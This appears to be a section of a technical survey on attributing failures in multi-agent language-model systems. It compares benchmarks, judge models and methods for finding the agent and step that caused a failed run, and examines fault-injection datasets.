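A developer who has dozens of failures from the same team can also ask which agent causes most of them. GPT-4o answered this question better than its verdicts on single failures would suggest. In the hand-crafted runs, the experts blamed Magentic-One's web browser agent most often, and so did GPT-4o with all three methods. With two of the three, it also correctly identified the two most frequently blamed agents.

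A judge can rank agents correctly by how many failures they cause even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong, provided that its mistakes don't all blame the same agent. Suppose that a browser agent causes 60 of 100 failures, an orchestrator 30 and a file reader 10. A judge names the right agent 55% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two. It will blame the browser agent about 42 times, the orchestrator 32 times and the file reader 26 times. The ranking is correct, although the judge undercounts the failures caused by the browser agent. A developer could use these totals to choose which agent to work on first, but not to find a particular trace in which that agent caused the failure.

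If the judge consistently blamed the orchestrator for the browser agent's mistakes, more runs would not correct the totals. The Magentic-One result is also easier to achieve than it looks, because a judge that blamed the browser agent every time would rank it first too. Totalling blame across runs doesn't work for steps, because step 12 of one run has no particular relation to step 12 of another.

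### What current models can do

GPT-4o's scores are now history. Several groups have since run the original prompts with models from 2026. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Claude Opus 5, while Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna. Luo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues compared eleven models on the algorithm-generated runs, of which GPT-5.5 did best, and tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 separately. Their step-level accuracies were:

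| Model | Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | All-at-once | 46.4% | 22.4% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | Step-by-step | 42.4% | 25.9% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | All-at-once | 39.7% | 3.4% | Luo and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | All-at-once | 27.4% | 18.4% | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Step-by-step | 32.0% | 19.0% | Jin and colleagues |
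| GPT-5.5 | All-at-once | 45.2% | not tested | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | All-at-once | 45.2–50.0% | not tested | Zhao and colleagues |

The test conditions differed. Luo and colleagues gave the model the right answer, whereas the Opus 5 scores from Bakish and colleagues were obtained without it. Zhao and colleagues cut every step to 1,500 characters. Still, all-at-once results on the short traces have clearly improved since GPT-4o, which found the faulty step about one time in eight.

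Giving the model the task's correct answer also seems to matter less now. When Bakish and colleagues gave Opus 5 the answer, all four of its step-level scores fell, though only by two or three runs each. The contrast between the all-at-once and step-by-step methods has weakened too. Opus 5 found more of the faulty steps in short traces with all-at-once, and on the hand-crafted runs it named the right agent more often with step-by-step (58.6%) than with all-at-once (50.0%).

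Oddly, Sonnet 5.5 named the right agent in 62.1% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only two of 58. Counting errors may explain part of the gap. The original prompt presents the trace as a list of messages and explains how to number them, so a model that spots the error in a long trace may still have to count messages to find the step number.

The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. Luo and colleagues also tested a prompt called A2P, which asks the model to propose a cause, imagine correcting it and predict what would follow. As with the plain all-at-once prompt, the model reads the whole trace in one pass, and it uses almost the same number of tokens. With A2P, Sonnet 5.5 found the faulty step in 29.3% of the hand-crafted runs. A model's score with the plain prompt can therefore be far below what it can achieve by reading the trace.

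Faulty steps remain hard to find in very long traces. Luo and colleagues ran the same methods on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, without giving the model the correct task answers. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model, all-at-once identified the responsible agent in 42.0% of runs and the exact step in 1.4%. Step-by-step found the exact step in 7.6% of runs but used about 950,000 tokens per trace. Their own method, CoLFA, was the most accurate in the comparison, finding the step in 21.8% of runs with this model.

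### The best scores on Who&When

Naagarajan and Streif list the best published step-level accuracies as 52% on the algorithm-generated runs and 28% on the hand-crafted runs. They credit both to RAFFLES, a method in which one model proposes a faulty step and others check the proposal against set criteria. The 52% matches the 51.6% that Bakish and colleagues list for RAFFLES with Claude Sonnet 4. The origin of the 28% is less clear, because Bakish and colleagues list only 22.4% for RAFFLES on the hand-crafted runs.

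Newer results exceed both figures. On the algorithm-generated runs, the highest score appears to be 58.7%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained it in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* by combining CORRECT, which draws on condensed records of earlier errors, with DuoTrace, a filter that picks out unusual steps for the model to read. On the hand-crafted runs, the highest score from reading a single trace appears to be 36.2%, which Luo and colleagues obtained when they reran RAFFLES with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gave it the right answer to the task.

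| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Qwen3.5-plus | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| RAFFLES, rerun | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.6% | 36.2% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% |

Most of these methods reorganise or filter the trace before a model judges it, while ReCast trains a small network on a language model's internal signals. The extra work can take many more tokens. In the rerun, RAFFLES used about 53,500 tokens per trace, compared with 12,400 for all-at-once and 10,700 for CoLFA. Another method, FAMAS, scores higher still on the hand-crafted runs, at 41.4%, but it needs more than one trace because it replays the task and compares the resulting runs.

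The dataset is too small to rank these methods with much confidence. The score of 36.2% on the hand-crafted runs is 21 correct steps out of 58, and sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 24% to 49%. The 58.7% score is 74 out of 126, with a range of about 50% to 67%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* also found that a predictor that never checks one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1 on each benchmark the paper examined, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model traced the error through the run.

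## Do fuller traces and better-organised evidence help?

A judge can miss the faulty step because the trace lacks the information that would reveal the mistake, or because it contains so much else. Recording more of the run helps with the first problem but may worsen the second, so researchers have also looked for better ways to organise what a judge reads.

### What each agent saw

The traces in Who&When mostly contain what the agents wrote, so a failure can have several possible explanations. In the museum run, the researcher may have found a page with figures for both years and copied the wrong one. The search tool may have returned only an old page. Or the orchestrator may have planned to ask for 2023 but left the year out of its message to the researcher. The researcher's output would be 4.1 million in all three cases, but each would need a different fix.

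The TraceElephant benchmark preserves these differences. Chen and colleagues sent every request from an agent to its language model through a program that stored the request and the reply. The benchmark therefore contains each agent's full input, output and any tool results at each step. It also includes metadata about the whole run, such as the agents' instructions, their tools and the system's code. Of 380 recorded runs, 220 failed: 85 from CaptainAgent teams, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. For SWE-Agent, the labels name a component, such as planning or tool use, instead of an agent.

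Three annotators with experience of debugging agent teams labelled the failures in much the same way as the Who&When experts.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the traces and measured how often GPT-4o still found the labelled agent and step. They tested the all-at-once prompt and an agentic judge, which could list all the outputs and open the full record of any step. Both received the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

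| What the judge could read | Agent, all-at-once | Step, all-at-once | Agent, agentic judge | Step, agentic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

The agentic judge found the right step in 30% of the 220 runs, up from 17%, a difference of about 29 runs. The paper's headline gain of 76% is the relative increase. The inputs matter more than the metadata, and the two overlap, probably because an agent's input already contains its instructions.

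These gains are large enough to matter, but the comparison somewhat favours the full traces. The annotators had read the inputs when they chose the labels, so a judge that sees only outputs is scored against labels that may rest on evidence it doesn't have. Who&When also has this problem. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 runs and concluded that a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone in at least 21% of them.

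Even with full traces, GPT-4o rarely found early mistakes in Magentic-One's runs. Its step-level accuracy was 8% when the labelled step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early planning error may look reasonable until a search based on it fails much later. Letting the judge look up individual steps added only about two percentage points to the all-at-once score, and letting it rerun part of the task added another three.

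Fuller recording also has practical drawbacks. Inputs can contain private data and confidential instructions, and they make the trace far longer because they repeat much of the earlier conversation.

### Failures in long runs

To study length, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 natural failures, meaning those without an injected mistake, in *LongRCA Bench*. The runs come from five existing benchmarks. TravelPlanner, where agents plan trips, supplied 685 runs, and the rest involve software repair, terminal commands, websites and customer services. The median run has 145 steps and the longest has 728. Half of the runs continue for at least 48 steps after the labelled step, and 28.4% continue for more than 100.

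In one TravelPlanner run, a user wanted a three-day trip for at most $1,200. At step 73, the accommodation agent began recording nightly prices as totals for two nights. The team chose a flat at $317 a night, and a verifier approved the budget and later rechecked the accommodation without noticing the error. A manager then corrected an unrelated sum but not the lodging total. The flights cost $596 and two nights cost $634, so the plan was $30 over budget before meals were counted. The final itinerary appeared at step 220, 147 steps after the first wrong record.

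The label for this run is step 73. Under LongRCA's rules, the label is the earliest step that introduces a decisive error nobody repairs, even if a verifier later misses it. In the museum run, that would be the researcher's step 2, whereas TraceElephant's label would be the verifier's step 4. The TravelPlanner label also depends on the annotator's view of why the run failed. The benchmark's own evaluator had rejected the itinerary for other reasons and never ran its budget test.

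Twenty-two graduate students labelled the runs, usually taking 30 to 40 minutes for each. When two students independently labelled the same run in the main round, they named the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. Two experts resolved the disagreements, and the final review removed 60 of the 1,200 runs because their labels were still ambiguous or poorly supported. Still, a judge that disagrees with the final label may have chosen a step that one of the students would have chosen.

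With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the all-at-once prompt found the labelled step in 7.6% of runs, step-by-step in 5.3% and binary search in 3.4%. ECHO, which arranges the trace in a hierarchy of context and has several model analysts vote, reached 13.2%. The same model scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When with the methods other than RCTA, but the two collections differ in tasks and teams as well as length.

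In LongRCA, all-at-once accuracy fell from 21.4% on runs of up to 63 steps to 1.9% on runs of more than 220 steps. The shorter runs also come from different tasks, so length may not explain the whole decline.

Naming the responsible role was also hard. All-at-once was right in 26.2% of the runs and ECHO in 27.5%, while always naming the role most often at fault in each source benchmark would be right in 40.3%.

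### Retrieving the relevant steps

Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose a method called Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA), which shortens the trace before the judge makes its decision. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. A program divides the trace into segments of at most 80 new steps and usually no more than 32,000 characters.
2. The model summarises each segment and lists steps that may have contributed to the failure.
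3. The model combines the summaries into an outline of the whole run.
4. The program retrieves the original text of up to 80 suspected steps. It adds earlier handoffs, the recorded messages in which one agent told another what to do.
5. The model compares the instructions with what the agents did and names a role and a step.
6. The program checks that both exist in the trace and asks the model to try again if they don't.

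The handoffs help the judge decide whether an agent made a mistake or followed a bad instruction. In a 162-step software repair, for example, the instruction at step 27 was to create a new parser, but it didn't include connecting the parser to the function that needed it. Of the six methods compared, only RCTA identified step 27, and it did so with all four judge models.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared the methods with five judges on LongRCA-Mini, a fixed sample of 200 runs with 40 from each source. The comparison includes FALAT, which models how errors spread. FALAT first records links between decisions, tool outputs and messages. It uses these links to separate the source of an error from the steps that carried it onward, then discards weak candidates and verifies the rest. In the museum run, the links would lead from the final answer through the subtraction to the researcher's figure.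 The calculator would count as a carrier. Step-level accuracy was:

| Judge | All-at-once | ECHO | FALAT | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 18.0% | 14.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 20.5% | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 13.5% |

RCTA found the most steps with every judge, although its lead over FALAT with the smallest model was only five runs. FALAT beat the plain prompt with three judges and did worse with the other two. FALAT's dependence on the judge makes some sense, since a model that draws the wrong links will follow them to the wrong source.

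On the full benchmark, RCTA reached 24.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An average LongRCA trace has about 182,000 characters, so RCTA splits it into at least six segments and makes at least eight model calls. The methods didn't have equal token budgets, so extra computation may account for some of the gain. It can't account for all of it, because step-by-step reading also makes many calls and did worse than a single call.

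Retrieval still loses a lot of evidence. In a separate test of RCTA's components, the retrieved text contained the labelled step in 63% of runs, and the judge chose that step in 28%. Removing the handoffs lowered overall accuracy by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. In the 41 runs where the labelled step was itself a handoff, accuracy fell much more, from 51.2% to 24.4%.

RCTA's answers also vary between runs. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran the complete method three times on 30 traces, any two runs chose the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

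### Building a causal graph

CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, turns the trace into a graph before searching it. A language model divides the run into subtasks and describes each agent's part in them as an observation, a thought, an action and a result. Links between subtasks and between agents describe how an earlier deviation could cause a later anomaly. Links between steps show which output became which input.

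For each subtask, the model then writes a "virtual oracle" that describes what success would have looked like. It states the goal, the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the evidence to check and the criteria for accepting the result. For the museum run, the oracle for the research subtask might require a figure for each museum, with a source dated 2023.

CHIEF searches backwards from the last subtask. It compares each subtask with its oracle, then examines the agents within the ones that failed, and finally those agents' steps. In the museum run, this should leave the researcher's figure, the verifier's approval and the wrong subtraction result as candidates. A last stage screens them:

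- If a step received valid inputs and produced a bad output, CHIEF attributes the error to that step. If the inputs were already bad, it looks further upstream. This clears the calculator.
- If agents were stuck in a loop, CHIEF blames the planner for repeating the same command despite errors. It blames the agent carrying out the work if the planner kept trying sensible alternatives.
- If a later step repaired the error, CHIEF drops the candidate.

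With DeepSeek-V3.2 and the right answer to the task, the parts of CHIEF gave the following step-level accuracies on Who&When:

| Version | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once prompt | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Graph only | 24.6% | 19.0% |
| Graph and oracles | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| Graph and final screening | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| All parts | 52.0% | 29.3% |

The graph alone helped find the step, but on the hand-crafted runs it lowered agent-level accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. The paper suggests that the graph was too dense for the judge to use well. The complete method raised agent-level accuracy to 77.6%. On these longer runs, it found the correct step in only four more of the 58 runs than either two-part version did.

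CHIEF used about 55,100 tokens for each hand-crafted trace, roughly 2.5 times as many as the all-at-once method, and about 19,500 for each algorithm-generated trace, roughly 3.3 times as many. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, its step-level accuracy fell to 45.6% on the algorithm-generated traces but didn't change on the hand-crafted ones.

CHIEF also relies on worked examples that a developer may not have. To divide a task into subtasks, it retrieves two examples from a store of 198 solved tasks. Those tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, which also supplied the questions in Who&When, though CHIEF excludes the question under investigation. A developer working in a new field would first have to write comparable solutions.

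The paper's wider comparison with eight baselines is less informative than the table above. Its binary search scores, for example, come from the original Who&When study, which used GPT-4o. GraphTracer, another baseline, also builds a graph of how information passes between steps, but uses it to create synthetic failures for training an 8-billion-parameter model, so its scores reflect training as well as the graph.

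Sun, Li and colleagues propose a simpler way to narrow the search in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*. Their method first identifies the part of the trace that contains the failure, then looks for the step within it.

### Imagining a correction

The A2P prompt, which Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, introduced, leads the judge through the decisive-error test in a single answer. For each suspected error, the judge goes through three stages:

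1. **Abduction:** infer a hidden reason for the agent's action, such as a false assumption. For the museum run, this might be that the researcher read the wrong row of a table.
2. **Action:** write the smallest correction, such as "4.6 million".
3. **Prediction:** simulate the next three to five turns and decide whether the task would now succeed.

The judge then names the earliest step whose correction it expects to work.

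The three stages come from the theory of causal models, where a known mechanism determines what follows an intervention. The next state can be written as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ), where εₜ stands for unobserved influences such as what the agent believed. An investigator who knew f could estimate εₜ from what happened, replace aₜ and calculate the new outcome. Nobody can write down f for a team of language models, so the judge guesses it along with εₜ and the correction. A simulation of four turns reaches the final answer in the museum run, but in a run of 130 steps it may stop long before the end, and the judge has to guess the rest.

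CHIEF's "counterfactual" screening has the same limitation. Neither method changes the step and reruns the agents from that point. A judge may predict that the museum's verifier would have accepted 4.6 million, but if the verifier rejected every figure without a second source, the prediction would be wrong and the method would not detect the error. Qi and colleagues therefore classify structured representations and graph-based diagnosis as "causal-adjacent", separate from strict causal inference.

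Weng and colleagues compared A2P with the all-at-once prompt on Who&When, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for both. (An AI system called DeepScientist did about 95% of the work for the paper, including the experiments and the writing.) With A2P, step-level accuracy rose from 16.7% to 47.5% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 12.1% to 29.3% on the hand-crafted ones. A2P took about 25% more time and tokens than the all-at-once prompt, so it needs much less computation than CHIEF.

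However, A2P also numbers every step. Without the numbers, step-level accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs fell to 17.8%, barely above the plain prompt, while agent-level accuracy hardly changed. Apparently, the judge had often identified the right message but miscounted its position. Weng and colleagues don't report results for a plain prompt with numbered steps, so it is unclear how much causal reasoning improves accuracy.

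The reasoning stages do seem to improve accuracy once the steps are numbered. Removing abduction lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on the algorithm-generated runs and 8.6 on the hand-crafted ones, and removing prediction lowered it by 7.1 and 12.1 points. But the losses on the hand-crafted runs amount to five and seven runs, and the scores vary. In another test, the version that Weng and colleagues adopted as their final design scored 43.8% and 23.1%, below the headline figures for both sets.

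### Checking a list of possible failures

A judge can check for specific errors instead of asking an open question. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with 14 error modes much like those in MAST and turns each into a hypothesis that names no agent, such as "An agent skipped necessary verification or validation steps in the trajectory."

The judge checks one hypothesis at a time against the whole trace and decides whether the trace supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. The prompt steers the judge towards leaving it open if a later step corrected the error or the error didn't affect the outcome. When the trace supports a hypothesis, the judge also names the agents responsible. For the museum run, it might report that the verifier skipped a check and that the researcher departed from the task by using the wrong year. The output wouldn't show which error came first,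 because VerifyMAS doesn't identify steps.

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on Aegis-Bench, a set of 600 runs with labels for faulty agents and their error modes. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, micro-F1, which combines precision and recall over all cases, rose from 37.5 to 49.5 for agents and from 20.7 to 28.0 for error modes. For complete pairs of agent and error mode, it hardly changed, from 7.4 to 7.6. The underlying precision and recall show how the method achieved this:

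| GPT-4.1 on Aegis-Bench | Precision, direct prompt | Precision, VerifyMAS | Recall, direct prompt | Recall, VerifyMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 45.7% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 63.9% |
| Error mode | 24.6% | 17.4% | 14.8% | 71.3% |
| Agent and error mode | 9.3% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 32.4% |

VerifyMAS found many more of the labelled errors by reporting far more errors. It reported about four error modes for every one in the labels, and more than four in five of the modes it reported were wrong. Runs in the wider collection from which Aegis-Bench comes have an average of 2.6 labelled errors. If the errors in each run were all of different modes, reporting all 14 modes for every run would give a precision of about 19% and a micro-F1 of about 31, which is higher than GPT-4.1 scored with VerifyMAS. This F1 would be somewhat lower if two agents made the same kind of error in some runs. The gain in error-mode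 F1 is therefore weak evidence that VerifyMAS diagnoses errors better.

The results for naming agents are more encouraging on Aegis-Bench, where recall more than doubled and precision fell only slightly. But on Who&When, agent-level micro-F1 was almost unchanged with GPT-4.1 and fell from 55.6 to 43.3 with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Checking every hypothesis also means reading the trace 14 times. Qiao and colleagues report that the running time is still competitive with that of other methods, partly because each verdict is only a few words long. A developer might reasonably use the method to make a checklist for a human reader, who could discard the false alarms, but it would be a poor basis for automatic repairs.

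Two related methods add evidence to the judge's general impression of the trace. AgentRx checks the run against constraints and bases its diagnosis on the violations it finds. CORRECT retrieves patterns distilled from failures that people have annotated, so it needs labelled cases before it can help.

### Stronger judges

Most of these gains come from models that read long traces poorly without help. Bakish and colleagues separate how a trace is represented from how a judge reads it, and find that accuracy depends on both. They point to observability systems, which organise a run by its components, actions and dependencies so an investigator can go straight to the relevant parts.

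Better models may make some of this organisation unnecessary for short traces, but it still helps substantially with long ones. On LongRCA-Mini, RCTA raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol identified the labelled step from 17% to 30%.

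## Where do thousands of labelled failures come from?

The methods described so far leave the judge unchanged. Researchers can also train a model specifically for attribution, but they need thousands of failed runs with known causes, more than people can practically label by hand. The Who&When experts needed 27 minutes per run. At that rate, one expert would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to label the 9,533 runs in Aegis, a synthetic collection from 2025.

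Other hand-labelled collections are also small. Zhao and colleagues list AgentErrorBench, with 200 failures from a household game, web shopping and GAIA, and CUAErrorBench, with 204 failures of agents that operate a computer. AgentProcessBench labels 8,509 steps, but these come from only 1,000 runs. Its labels mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, so they don't identify the step that caused a failure.

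Language models aren't yet accurate enough to take over the labelling. GPT-4o found the right step in about one run in seven, so a model trained on its labels would mostly learn from wrong ones. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, call this a "scalability deadlock", because models need more data to get better at attribution but aren't yet good enough to produce it. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a method that avoids the problem by training on 103 successful runs and using 88 hand-labelled failures only for testing. The more common solution is fault injection, in which researchers put a known mistake into a successful run and keep the run if it then fails.

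### Corrupting successful runs

Kong and colleagues produce their data in four stages:

1. A team solves a task. All its agents run on GPT-4o-mini with a fixed random seed and at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most probable next token. Only runs that reach the right answer go on to the next stage.
2. Each successful run gets several injection plans. A plan lists the agents to corrupt and one or more error modes for each, taken from the 14 in MAST.
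3. The team attempts the task again. When a targeted agent's turn comes, a second language model, the manipulator, either alters what the agent reads or replaces what it writes.
4. A program checks the new answer. If it is wrong, the run enters the collection, with the injection plan as its label.

Suppose the museum team first answers correctly. The researcher reports 4.6 million visitors for museum A, the verifier approves the figure without checking the year, and the orchestrator answers 1.6 million. The injection plan targets the researcher, with "disobeying the task specification" as the error mode. On the second attempt, the manipulator replaces 4.6 million with 4.1 million, the figure for 2022. The verifier again approves without checking, and the orchestrator answers 1.1 million. Kong and colleagues would keep this run because the injected error made the answer wrong. They would have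 discarded it if the verifier had caught the wrong year and the team had still reached 1.6 million.

Aegis labels include agents and error modes but never steps, so a model can learn from them which agents went wrong and how, but not when. In this run, the label would include the researcher and the error mode, but it wouldn't show that the error occurred at step 2 rather than step 3, where the researcher also acted.

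The 9,533 runs come from six frameworks and six task sets. About three in five are attempts at maths or science problems. GAIA, which supplied many of the questions in Who&When, contributed only 954 runs, the fewest of any task set. GPT-4o-mini grades the answers in those runs, so a grading error can label a success as a failure. Magentic-One and SmolAgents, the two frameworks whose agents rely on tools, together produced less than a tenth of the runs.

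Many injection plans didn't make the team fail. Kong and colleagues give these figures for five of the frameworks:

| Framework | How the agents work together | Agents | Average number corrupted | Plans that caused a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | They argue and reach a consensus | 3 | 1.9 | 76.5% |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs specialists | 5 | 1.0 | 54.5% |
| MacNet | They pass work along a network | 4 | 3.6 | 51.4% |
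| AgentVerse | Solvers, critics and an evaluator | 4 | 3.0 | 43.8% |
| DyLAN | Their connections change during a run | 4 | 2.9 | 34.1% |

Kong and colleagues suggest that DyLAN's figure may be low because the system can correct itself. The number of agents corrupted is more troubling. In MacNet, the manipulator targeted nearly the whole team, which is an odd way to model a natural failure. It also makes the faulty agents easy to name, because a judge that blamed every agent would usually be close to right.

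When a run has several injected errors, the label may also include some that did not cause the failure. The collection contains 24,843 injected errors, an average of 2.6 per run. A wrong answer shows that the errors together were enough to spoil the run, but not that each one mattered. If the manipulator had also made the museum calculator leave out its working, the label would include the calculator, although correcting it would not have changed the answer.

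Kong and colleagues checked their labels by asking three experts, who hadn't seen the labels, to name the root error mode in each of 100 failures. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.85 and with the automatic labels at an average of 0.81. Both figures are high, but it is unclear how the comparison treated runs with several injected errors. Agreement may also be high because the injected mistakes are unusually obvious.

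The other check compared Aegis with two collections of natural failures, using vectors that represent the meaning of whole traces. The average Aegis trace was 0.521 away from the average trace in one of these collections, while the two natural collections were 0.490 apart. This suggests that Aegis traces resemble natural ones in subject matter and general style. It is weak evidence that the mistakes are similar, since an injected error may be one sentence in a long conversation and would hardly change the vector for the whole trace.

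### Correcting natural failures

The pipeline in *AgenTracer* also uses runs that failed without interference. It collects successes and failures from six frameworks, including MetaGPT and AutoGen, on coding, maths and general assistant tasks. For each failure, it searches for the decisive error by trying corrections in order.

DeepSeek-R1 writes the corrections. It reads the run, any error messages from tools and the right answer to the task, then proposes a small change to the first step. It is told not to reveal the complete solution. The agents continue from the changed step. If they still fail, DeepSeek-R1 goes back to the original run and tries the next step. The first correction that leads to success determines the label, and if none does, the run gets no label.

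DeepSeek-R1 can produce useful labels in this procedure even though it is poor at finding errors by reading, because the replay provides the test. When it read the hand-crafted Who&When runs without the right answers, it named the labelled step in only 6.9% of them.

But DeepSeek-R1 has access to the correct answer, which could lead it to label a step before the real mistake. In the museum run, it starts with the orchestrator's plan at step 1, which was sound. From the correct answer of 1.6 million, it can infer that museum A's figure is probably the problem, so it might add "make sure the figure for museum A isn't from 2022" to the plan. This hint doesn't reveal the solution, but the researcher now reports 4.6 million and the team succeeds. The algorithm then labels the orchestrator at step 1 and stops before it reaches the researcher's mistake. Because it doesn't separately check that the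 original action was wrong, it may label any early step where a hint can make the run succeed.

Chance can have the same effect. The algorithm tries each correction once and doesn't compare it with a replay of the original action. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of success whenever it continues from a sound step, whether or not the correction helped. If the real error is at step 11, the search has to test ten earlier steps first, and the chance that at least one of those replays succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Ten per cent may be too low for some agents, since more than a quarter of Canale and Soulis's replays succeeded without any correction.

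A label can also fall on a step after the faulty one. If DeepSeek-R1 can't write a correction that works at the faulty step, perhaps because the task is hard, the search moves on and either labels a later step or drops the run. The natural failures in the collection are therefore ones that DeepSeek-R1 could repair with a single change.

*AgenTracer* also describes an injection stage for successful runs. The program picks several steps at random, has DeepSeek-R1 corrupt one of them and lets the agents continue. It keeps the first resulting failure and moves on to the next run. Unlike in Aegis, each injected failure has exactly one planted mistake, and the label includes the step. The two stages together produced over 2,000 labelled runs. An extended version, which *ASCon* (2026) uses, has 3,208 runs for training and 790 for testing.

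*StepFinder* (2026) uses a cheaper method, in which a language model receives a failed trace, the question, the right answer and a description of the team, and writes a new trace with a different root error. Writing 17 traces for each of 92 tasks gave 1,564 training examples, and writing 14 for each of another 186 tasks gave 2,604. Because the model also makes up the other agents' reactions, the label depends on whether it correctly predicted how the team would have behaved. For example, a real verifier might have caught the invented error.

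### Injecting one error at a known step

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, use fault injection to build a much larger successor to Who&When. They argue that Who&When's 184 text-only runs can't represent the range of tasks agents now do, and that hand labelling becomes even harder once agents work with images and video. Their benchmark has 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing test sets, covering text, images and video.

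Each failure begins as a successful run. The program replays the recorded steps exactly up to a chosen point, so the agents cannot behave differently before the error is injected. Xu and Gao (2026) explain in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the program then adds an instruction to the agent's prompt for one step, which makes it err, and lets the run resume. In the museum example, the program would copy the orchestrator's plan from the successful run and instruct the researcher to get the year wrong. The researcher would write its own wrong message at step 2, and the other agents would respond to it as usual.

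Each label records the agent, the step and the error mode. The published dataset, *whowhen pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), has 17 error modes in six categories: perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. Some of these modes are not in MAST, such as misidentifying an object in an image. Many runs involve a single agent, and their labels leave the agent blank.

In one household-game run that Xu and Gao reproduce, the agent substitutes a CD for a mobile phone. In another, it declares a book ready to be put away before finding one. The agent had noted in an earlier step that the book wasn't there, so a careful reader could detect the contradiction. The text part of the benchmark contains 6,257 runs from eight agent systems, but 3,276 of them come from smolagents, so a model's overall score depends heavily on its results for that system.

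Liu and colleagues report that how models attribute failures varies systematically with the type of material, the prompting method and the model family. The prompting method had a large effect when Jin and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 1,251 of the text runs. The model found the faulty step in 33.3% of them with the all-at-once prompt and 63.6% with the step-by-step prompt. On the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, the same switch had raised its accuracy by less than five percentage points.

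A random guess was right in 25.7% of the Who&When Pro runs, so many of them must be very short, and the all-at-once score is only modestly better than chance. The step-by-step score is much higher, probably partly because of how Liu and colleagues made the failures. Every step before the injection comes from a run that succeeded, so a judge that reads forwards and stops at the first error meets relatively few earlier flaws. Natural failures often contain several earlier mistakes that could make the judge stop too soon.

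### How much does a planted mistake reveal?

In fault injection, the program that plants a mistake records its location, which avoids the frequent disagreements among LongRCA's annotators about where a mistake occurred. Fault injection can also produce rare kinds of error on demand. Each of the 14 modes appears between 1,513 and 2,310 times in Aegis, so a model trained on it sees many examples of every mode, though it may also learn to predict rare mistakes too often.

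An injected mistake may not have caused the failure that follows it, because a team that succeeded once might have failed on another attempt anyway. Suppose that 20% of continuations from step 2 fail when the researcher reports the right figure, and 60% fail when it reports the wrong one. About a third of the failures collected after injecting the wrong figure would probably have happened without it. Resuming the run several times from the same point without the injected mistake would give an estimate of this share. Kong and colleagues reduce the problem by running the agents at temperature 0, although a web search can still return different pages on the second attempt.

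The agents may also make mistakes of their own after the injection. In the museum example, the verifier's missing check was a natural fault, already present in the successful run, where it did no harm. The missing check matters once the researcher's figure is wrong, but the label still names only the researcher. Under Chen and colleagues' rule for TraceElephant, the correct label would be the verifier. A model trained on the injected label would learn to ignore a fault that a developer might well want to fix.

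Another difference, which is harder to remove, is that injection starts with tasks the team has already solved, whereas natural failures are concentrated in tasks that are difficult for it. A researcher agent that can't find a figure may try several searches, misread a page and finally guess, while an injected mistake usually appears in the middle of otherwise competent work. The natural failures in *AgenTracer* don't have this problem, but their labels are less certain.

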